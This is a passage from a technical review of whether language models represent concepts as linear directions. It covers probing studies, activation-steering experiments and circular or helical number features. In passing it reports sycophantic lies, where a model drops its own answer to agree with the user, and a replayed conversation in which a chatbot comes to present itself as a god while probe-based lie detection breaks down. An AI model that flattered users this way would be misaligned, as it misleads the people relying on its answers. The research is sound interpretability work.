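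In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained model for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than for its colour. They number the layers from 0 to 7.

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
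| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for "mine or yours", rising from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent across the layers. (The untrained baseline in Nanda and colleagues' work, 34 to 37 per cent, is hard to interpret. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53 per cent of the time, and Li and colleagues' untrained network gave 71 to 73 per cent.)

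The colour probe failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. The four combinations of m and t are the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so no straight line can separate black from white. A model could therefore represent both m and t linearly even though a linear probe could not read the colour. The probe could still recognise empty tiles. If it did so perfectly and guessed the colour of each disc, it would score about 76 per cent, close to the 75 per cent that Nanda and colleagues observed.

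They also tested whether the model used the directions. If it did, adding a tile's "mine" vector to the activations should change the predicted legal moves to those for a board on which that disc has changed colour. The intervention reduced the average number of wrong predictions for the altered board from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 of the earlier, more complex method based on non-linear probes.

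### Choosing the concept after the test

The Othello result is often cited as a success for the linear representation hypothesis, since an apparent counterexample turned out to be linear. But it also lets defenders respond to any failed linear probe by saying that the researcher chose the wrong concept and that a related one would have worked.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with an example from physics. Suppose a model that computes gravitational forces contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this either a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

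The redefinition in Othello was reasonable because it had support beyond the probe's accuracy. The rules treat the two players symmetrically, so a player needs to distinguish "mine" from "yours" to find legal moves, and intervening on the model with the vectors also worked. Without such independent support, searching through many concepts until one fits would prove little. The original claim is still false, because a linear probe cannot read the colours of the discs at any layer of this model, although the information is there.

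### Place and time

Board states are discrete, and most earlier probing results also concerned categories. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked at continuous quantities in the Llama 2 models. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra" through the model, saved the activation at the last token, and used linear regression to predict coordinates or dates. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, gave these results on held-out names:

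| Dataset | Names | R², linear probe | R², non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Death years of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Dates of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

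The non-linear probes, networks with 256 hidden neurons, did hardly any better than the linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode both.

Gurnee and Tegmark also considered an objection to their reading, that the model might have no direction for latitude, only a separate direction for each country. A probe could then add up the country directions, each multiplied by that country's latitude. It would place every French city at about 46 degrees north and still achieve a high R², but the map would be in the probe's weights and not in the model. To test this, they left out whole countries when fitting the probe. On a measure of error for which random guessing gives 0.5, the 70-billion-parameter model's error on the missing countries was 0.164, compared with 0.071 when the probe's training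 data included them. The probes tended to get the direction of a missing country right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map and did not rule out the alternative.

More recent work makes the alternative look stronger. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on the same places and historical figures, but replaced the activations with the average of the word embeddings for each name. These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with about 0.88 and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles reached 0.79 and 0.80. Unlike word averages, these vectors can distinguish two towns with the same name.

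Most of Llama's advantage came from getting the country right. Predicting each place's position as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96, better than any of the probes. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, the probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe on the remainder could still partly order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. But when he held out a whole continent, probes on every kind of vector did worse than predicting the average.

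Place is linearly readable in these models, but much of what the probes detect is probably country membership. Barenholtz found a similar pattern for emotions. In stories written under instructions never to name the emotion, averaged word vectors were enough to identify the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent by chance. These averages involve no transformer or normalisation layers, so at least some linear readability arises without either.

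### True and false statements

Truth is a harder test because a probe for it should work on any subject. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements about one topic, either cities, numbers or Spanish words, and tested them on another. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

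A truth probe might succeed by detecting how probable a text is, since true statements are often more probable. Negation can separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although that completion makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained control probes on likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, so probability alone does not explain the truth probes' success.

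The direction that separated true from false statements about cities also did not always match the direction for the negated versions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the two directions were opposite in earlier layers, roughly orthogonal at one layer, and aligned in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues examined this at every layer of four newer models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false statement higher. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities scored close to 1 on new plain statements and about 0 on negated ones. They seem to have detected whether the city and the country belong together, which indicates truth only when the sentence has no "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. For arithmetic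 and statements that require counting, a readable truth direction appeared only in later layers.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They almost completely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Yet one probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specialised truth directions.

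The general direction may not represent a single concept, though. As with the country directions, one probe can be a sum of several specialised ones, each of which responds only to its own kind of statement. The steering results fit this explanation, since adding the specialised directions to activations made the model more confident in correct answers, while adding the general one made it slightly worse.

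Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes only moderately predicted how well one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.56). The prediction was almost perfect (R² = 0.98) when they used a version of the cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions and still give similar outputs.

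### Drift over a conversation

All these experiments used short, isolated texts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a factuality direction keeps its meaning in a longer exchange. They gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and trained a probe on the activation at that word to tell factual from non-factual answers.

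After a short prompt that announced "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, Lampinen and colleagues' first probe rated false answers to basic science questions as more factual than true ones. The probe may have learned only to detect the answer that the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data. This produced a direction that worked with and without the prompt.

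They then replayed whole conversations to the model and applied the improved probe at each turn. In one conversation a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally presents itself as a god. On general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the probe stayed roughly as accurate as before. On questions related to the conversation, its readings reversed. For example, it classified the denial that the model has subjective experiences as factual at the start, but later classified the claim that the model has them as factual.

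The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions dropped from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. When the script had two chatbots argue for and against machine consciousness, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

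This is a problem for a fixed factuality direction, but it does not show that the direction moved, because the same vector w still separated true from false answers to general questions while it misjudged the others. A simpler explanation is that w has always represented something other than factuality, perhaps something like "what the current speaker would assert", which agrees with the facts in short prompts but departs from them in role play. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation, though they tested only a few conversations and have not identified the mechanism.

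On that explanation, the case resembles Othello, where the model also represented the board relative to the current player. It also invites the same suspicion, because the hypothesis failed a test and was saved by redefining the concept. To show that the new definition does more than save the hypothesis, someone would have to use it to predict which statements will switch sides in a new conversation. Until then, researchers who claim to have found a factuality direction have to state the contexts in which it holds, and a lie detector that works on isolated questions may fail in a long chat.

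### Readable but not necessarily used

A probe that beats suitable baselines on held-out data shows that a concept is linearly available at a certain place in the model, for a certain kind of text, but not that the model uses the concept. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in every training example and was therefore useless for the model's task. Probes could still read it from the model after training.

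Even when a model uses a concept, the concept's probe and steering vector can differ, for example because of interference from another concept. Suppose activations have the form h = (t + f, f), where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is some unrelated concept. The probe (1, −1) recovers t exactly because it subtracts f. But changing t alone requires moving along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the probe. Adding (1, −1) to an activation would also change f. The difference between the average true and average false activation points along (1, 0).

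Marks and Tegmark found that two probes can classify statements about equally well but differ widely in how much their vectors affect the model. They trained both probes on statements about cities, then used each probe's vector to shift activations in Llama 2 13B so that the model would treat false statements as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones, the logistic regression vector scored 0.13 and the mass-mean vector 0.77.

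*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. It used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then compared the features that the probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's output. The two groups overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing features in the overlap changed up to 27 per cent of the outputs, compared with 6 per cent for features important only to the probe and 1 per cent for random features. The gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly readable in all four models tested, but that in Qwen3 14B the corresponding directions had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

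A model can also rely only partly on the directions that probes find, as the Othello model does. Its board directions clearly affect its moves, even late in the game. But from about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than their probes needed to read the whole board. The model must therefore have another way of finding legal moves, perhaps a simpler rule that works when few tiles are empty.

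## Evidence from activation steering

Probing cannot show whether a model uses what a probe finds, so researchers also intervene. In activation steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. If one fixed vector makes any text more cheerful without otherwise changing it, that supports the claim of linear control. Successful steering is weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents the concept as a direction, although many researchers use it as evidence for this too. Adding a vector in some direction will change the output of almost any network, however it represents the concept.

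### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual method starts with two sets of texts, one that expresses the concept and one that does not. The researcher runs both through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe uses the same vector. To steer, the researcher replaces an activation h at that layer with h + αv and lets the later layers run as usual. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. The model's weights stay the same.

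Suppose two cheerful sentences have the activations (5, 2, 0) and (3, 2, −2), and two neutral ones have (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1). The averages are (4, 2, −1) and (2, 1, 1), and their difference is v = (2, 1, −2), which has length 3. A new sentence has h = (1, 3, 1). Its component along v, which is its dot product with v/3, is 1. Steering with α = 1 gives (3, 4, −1), with a component of 4, and α = 2 gives (5, 5, −3), with a component of 7.

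Researchers can also project out a direction, which means removing an activation's component along it. With u = v/||v||, this replaces h with h − (h·u)u, which gives about (0.33, 2.67, 1.67) in the example. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while projection moves each one by however much it takes to bring its component along v to zero. As Yao and colleagues point out, only addition depends on the length of v. A drawback of projection is that a component of zero is not necessarily neutral. The neutral sentences here have an average component of 1, so projection leaves the new sentence less cheerful than they are.

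Some newer methods rotate activations without changing their length, or move them along curved paths, but most of the evidence comes from plain addition.

### Early results

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", can be enough to make a useful steering vector. To steer GPT-2 XL towards weddings, they subtracted its activations on a blank prompt from its activations on "weddings". When they added the resulting vector at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the model's continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector.

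They also had two models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and used a separate classifier to check whether the sentiment had changed. Disfluency in the table is the perplexity a GPT-3 model assigned to the text, so higher numbers mean less natural writing.

| Model and change | Success, unsteered | Success, steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
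| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Steering helped in all four cases, but the models still often failed to change the sentiment, and their writing got worse.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested steering for truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention*, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention component) in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The best probe classified answers as true or false with 83.3 per cent accuracy. They steered only the 48 or so heads with the best probes. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised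 a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

The best-known example came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large set. It learns these vectors without labelled examples, and each one is a candidate concept direction.

For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. The largest had about 34 million features, roughly 65 per cent of which never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the active features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained using only text. A 2026 version of the paper reports that, in several languages,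 this feature was on average the most active one in the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. The public could try the altered model for 24 hours.

The feature's name may be too narrow, though. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature also responded weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to the paper, objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning the feature up therefore shows what it does at a very high value, but reveals much less about what it does at its usual values.

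### Why some direction nearly always works

Turner and colleagues consider steering stronger evidence for linear representation than probing, because it shows that the model uses the information, at least in the contexts they examined. But steering can succeed without a concept direction. Suppose f(h) measures some property of the output, such as the log odds that the next word is positive. If f is smooth, then for small α

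f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α v·∇f(h),

where the gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast f changes along each coordinate. Unless the gradient is zero, half of all directions raise f and the other half lower it. A direction that shifts the output is therefore almost always available, even if the network represents the property in a thoroughly non-linear way.

For example, let f(h) = h₁h₂, a product of two variables like the one that determines the colour of an Othello disc. At h = (1, 2), adding 0.1 × (1, 1) raises f from 2 to 2.31. At h = (−1, −2), f is also 2, but adding the same vector lowers it to 1.71. Someone who tested only the first point would report a steering vector for f, even though no single direction represents f.

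Li and colleagues found that a random direction raised LLaMA's score only from 30.5 to 31.2 per cent, while the difference of means raised it to 42.3 per cent. This comparison doesn't settle the matter. A random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to the gradient, so the approximation also predicts that it will do little. But Li and colleagues computed the difference of means without using the gradient, so the way true and false answers differ in the activations must line up, at least partly, with what later layers respond to.

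*From Weights to Activations* (2026) makes the related point, in defence of steering, that it needs only approximate or local linearity to succeed. Successful steering is therefore only weak evidence for anything more than local linearity.

Some results would be harder to explain by a local gradient alone. One would be that the same vector works in many contexts, even though the gradient generally differs between them. Another would be that the output keeps responding steadily to α far beyond the small steps for which the linear approximation holds. A third would be that the vector leaves other properties of the text unchanged, since an arbitrary direction that shifts one output will usually shift others too.

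### The same vector in different contexts

Li and colleagues applied their truthfulness vectors from TruthfulQA to three other sets of questions without adjusting anything. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA, and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The vectors generalised, but the gains were much smaller than on TruthfulQA.

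These are averages, which can hide failures on individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual inputs from 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits, opinions and other behaviour of AI assistants. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour being tested. They measured the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven values of α between −1.5 and 1.5. They defined steerability as the slope of this difference against α.

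The slope varied widely between inputs. In several datasets it was negative for almost half of the inputs, meaning that steering towards a behaviour made that behaviour less likely for those inputs. A vector unrelated to the behaviour should also push about half of the inputs the wrong way.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Although Tan and colleagues had randomised which answer was labelled A and which B, many vectors worked better when the desired answer was one particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". In some datasets, this difference explained much of the variation between inputs. Part of these vectors' effect was apparently to favour an answer format rather than the behaviour.

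Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model, and was similar for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, steering vectors that had worked well without them mostly still worked, though less well on average.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the reversals on 36 such datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering had the desired effect on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the inputs. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across the datasets.

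Before averaging, each pair of answers gives its own difference between two activations. Steering tended to be stronger and more reliable on datasets where these differences pointed in similar directions and where the two groups of activations overlapped little along v. It therefore worked best where the constant-offset claim was closest to true. This is some of the better evidence that successful steering has to do with concept directions, because we would have no reason to expect this pattern if steering only followed a convenient gradient.

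Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with a single direction per concept. They made steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors had similar effects. If several nearly orthogonal vectors steer a behaviour about equally well, the success of one does not show that it is *the* direction for that behaviour.

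*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, attributes the failures to behaviours that the model represents non-linearly, which a constant shift cannot capture. That is possible, but Tan and colleagues also suggest that a dataset may be of low quality or mix several behaviours that the model treats separately. In that case, each behaviour could still have its own direction. Both studies used only multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how often steering reverses in ordinary writing.

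### Response to strength

For small α, any smooth network gives a graded response, so only larger values are informative. Li and colleagues measured α in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction, and their best settings were 15 to 20. The model still wrote sensible answers at these values, which are far outside the heads' normal range. But the shift may have been modest compared with the whole residual stream, since each head contributes only a small part of it.

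As α increased further, the combined score rose and then fell. The model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but not as informative, so the fall does not mean that the truthfulness direction stopped working.

Normalisation also limits the graded response to steering. The component of h + αv along v grows in proportion to α, but the next part of the model receives a normalised copy. In the earlier example, the angle between the activation and v is 72 degrees without steering, 38 degrees at α = 1, 24 degrees at α = 2 and 6 degrees at α = 10. Once the activation points almost exactly along v, increasing α hardly changes this normalised input, and little of the original sentence is left in it. Very strong steering should therefore damage the generated text in any pre-norm model, whether or not v represents a concept.

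*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how steering strength, α, affected the output of Google's Gemma 2 models for hundreds of concepts. Steering at later layers made the concept more prominent as α increased, more or less throughout the range. At earlier layers, the concept became more prominent at first and then less so. At every layer, larger values of α made the model worse at following the user's instruction.

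### Side effects

Turner and colleagues checked for side effects by testing GPT-2 XL on nearly 30,000 factual sentences with and without the wedding vector. The model's chance of completing them correctly hardly changed. However, the test covered only single words, and in longer writing the sentiment vectors made the text 1.5 to 2.7 times as disfluent.

Steering with the truthfulness vectors also raised perplexity on ordinary web text, by about 43 per cent for Alpaca and roughly 100 per cent for Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA (calculated from the losses that Li and colleagues report). This is a large change for vectors that are supposed to affect only truthfulness, although Li and colleagues consider it relatively low.

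*AxBench* is the broadest test of control and side effects together. For each of 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues steered a model while it responded to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each method detected the concept in text.

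| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The success of prompting matters when choosing a method, but it is not evidence against concept directions. The low steering score for the difference of means is more relevant, because the same method has the highest detection score. The linear probe detects concepts equally well and steers even worse. So most of these concepts could be detected linearly but not controlled linearly, at least not with the same vector.

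There is often a better steering vector than the difference of means. ReFT-r1, which also adds multiples of a single vector, scored more than twice as high. However, it is trained directly to find vectors that make the model produce the desired text, so it could find one that works even if the model doesn't represent the concept along that direction.

The training data may also have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write the examples with the concept, but used the Gemma model they steered to write the examples without it. The difference of means therefore includes any difference in style between the two models.

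The sparse autoencoder's score also depends on how its features are labelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised method to choose and label the features, and came close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. Many of the autoencoder's directions evidently controlled something that the original labels described badly.

### Where in the model steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the accuracy of the logit lens predicts how well steering works for concepts that a single word can express, such as a country's continent. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. Billa measured how often this gave the correct next word. Across 24 concepts and five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91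 with the effect of steering. For continents, accuracy was about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as whether a number is odd or even, accuracy was below 0.05 and steering did almost nothing.

The correlation depended on carefully matched concepts. In a more varied collection of tasks it fell to 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

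Billa's explanation is a version of the first-order argument. The final readout is approximately linear, so adding v to an activation adds roughly v's logits to the output. Normalisation changes this slightly by dividing v's effect on the logits by the length of the activation. But steering close to the output should still work for any concept whose vector lines up with the right rows of the unembedding. Success there is mainly evidence about the unembedding, which is linear by design, and only weak evidence about how the rest of the model represents the concept.

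In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, steering the factual concepts had no effect, although a non-linear probe could recover most of the answers. Billa concludes that the model encodes the answers non-linearly in those layers. This doesn't follow, because the logit lens tests only the directions in the unembedding, and an ordinary linear probe might have found the answers along other directions.

The readout cannot explain the wedding vector's effect. The vector worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and Turner and colleagues added it only at the start of the prompt, so attention had to carry its effect to the words that followed. But it also worked at the first layer, where adding it is much like adding the word "weddings" to the prompt, so the model may have processed it as it would any prompt that mentions weddings. This is evidence that a model can handle a sum of two activations, which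 surprised Turner and colleagues because it was not trained on such sums. It is much weaker evidence that the topic of weddings has a direction of its own in the layers that follow.

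## Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts are not represented by a single direction. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle and numbers lie on a kind of spiral. Researchers who stress such cases think the linear representation hypothesis holds only in part. If they are right, an explanation of linearity also has to account for the exceptions. Normalisation alone cannot easily account for them, because a normalisation layer applies the same formula to every activation, whatever concepts it contains.

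### Irreducible features

A concept that takes up two dimensions is not automatically an exception, because it may just be two ordinary concepts side by side. A place's position on a map takes two numbers, but latitude and longitude can each have their own direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore set a stricter test. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if one can rotate and shift it so that its coordinates split into two groups that meet either of these conditions:

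- The two groups are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are.
- The feature is a mixture of two kinds of case that do not overlap, and in one of them the second group is always zero. A separate direction for each breed of dog would be an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves this.

A concept whose values lie on a circle can sometimes be split into two independent concepts, each with its own direction. For example, if the four seasons are equally common and lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), rotating the plane by 45 degrees puts them at the corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes. The two coordinates are then independent, so the circle reduces to two yes-or-no concepts. Seven days equally spaced on a circle cannot be split this way, because independent coordinates would require the points to form a rectangular grid,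 and the only grid with seven points is a single row.

Taken literally, the mixture condition would make any finite set of points reducible, because one can always draw a line through two of them. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. They used sparse autoencoders to look for candidates, reasoning that an autoencoder can only cover a circle with many similar vectors. They sorted the vectors of a GPT-2 autoencoder into 1,000 groups and scored each group for irreducibility. The groups for days of the week, years of the twentieth century, and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

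They found few other interpretable features of this kind, and do not know why. Few may exist, or the method may miss them.

### Do models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues gave models calendar arithmetic problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143.

They then located the plane in which the days form a circle and moved the activation at the day's token from one day's point to another's, such as from Monday's to Friday's. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, which left the two coordinates in the plane as the only information about the day at that token and layer. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Friday. When they tested points across the plane in Mistral, the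 model's answer depended on the angle. The circle also seems to be continuous, since phrases such as "very late on Monday" landed on Tuesday's side of Monday.

These results show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they add days by moving around it. Later work on numbers suggests a different method.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number a is approximately a fixed linear map applied to the list

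a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry grows steadily with a, and each period T adds a circle that a goes around once every T steps. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. (For whole numbers, the circle with T = 2 is really a line, because its sine is always zero. It separates even numbers from odd ones.)

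With this representation, a model can add numbers by adding angles. For T = 10, the number 27 sits at 252 degrees and 35 at 180 degrees. The angles sum to 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the angle for any number ending in 2, including the correct answer, 62. The other circles work the same way, and together they narrow down the answer. The model has to multiply coordinates to do this, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so adding the two activations would not be enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark find that in GPT-J, attention brings both helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

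They tested the fit by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21. The real activation raised it by 8.34, its nine largest principal components by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

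Calendar sums seem to rely on the same mechanism. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the month question into an addition prompt made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, this produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

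The addition takes place at the last token in layer 18, where 28 neurons perform much of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers alike. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months or days at the token that names the month or day, as Engels and colleagues had. At the last token, however, it appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. So in this model, the calendar circles seem to represent the input and the answer, while the arithmetic uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The computation still depends on multidimensional features, but one could not have guessed which ones from the shape of the calendar representations.

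### Is a circle still linear?

Lee and colleagues' counterexamples include the calendar circles, the number helix, a spiral for the periodic table, and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in the length of a vector. Others reply that a circle is not a counterexample, because it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues accept this and explain that they call the circles non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

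Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the fullest version of the reply in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah writes that the original definition combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and thinks only the second matters much. Linear behaviour means that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. A circle representing the days of the week can meet both conditions. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, along which only the intensity changes. Different days lie on different rays, so a probe for Wednesday can still find a fixed direction.

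This preserves much of the practical work on probes and autoencoders, but it means abandoning the idea that a model has a definite list of concept directions. As Olah notes, a circle contains infinitely many rays and none is privileged. The seven or twenty vectors that an autoencoder returns for the weekdays are therefore one way of dividing up a continuous object.

The constant-offset claim fails too. If the days are equally spaced around a circle, the vector from Monday to Tuesday and the vector from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart, so no single vector represents "one day later". A rotation by 51.4 degrees moves every day to the next, but this rotation, though a linear map, is not the addition of a steering vector.

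The reply could also apply to any concept with finitely many values, because any seven points lie in a subspace of at most six dimensions, and any hundred points in one of at most 99. The claim that a concept's values lie in some linear subspace is therefore trivial unless the subspace has far fewer dimensions than this maximum. The weekday circle easily meets this condition with two dimensions, and so does the helix, which needs eight for a hundred numbers.

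Hierarchies are a less clear case. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* fits a separate linear map, such as one from cities to countries, for each level of a hierarchy in each subject area. Inverting a map gives a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". The paper tests whether the maps generalise by training on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on places in Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method picked the right parent 68 per cent of the time for places, 93 per cent for organisations and 52 per cent for research topics. Swapping one parent's direction for another changed the model's preferred answer in 67, 57 and 35 per cent of cases, respectively.

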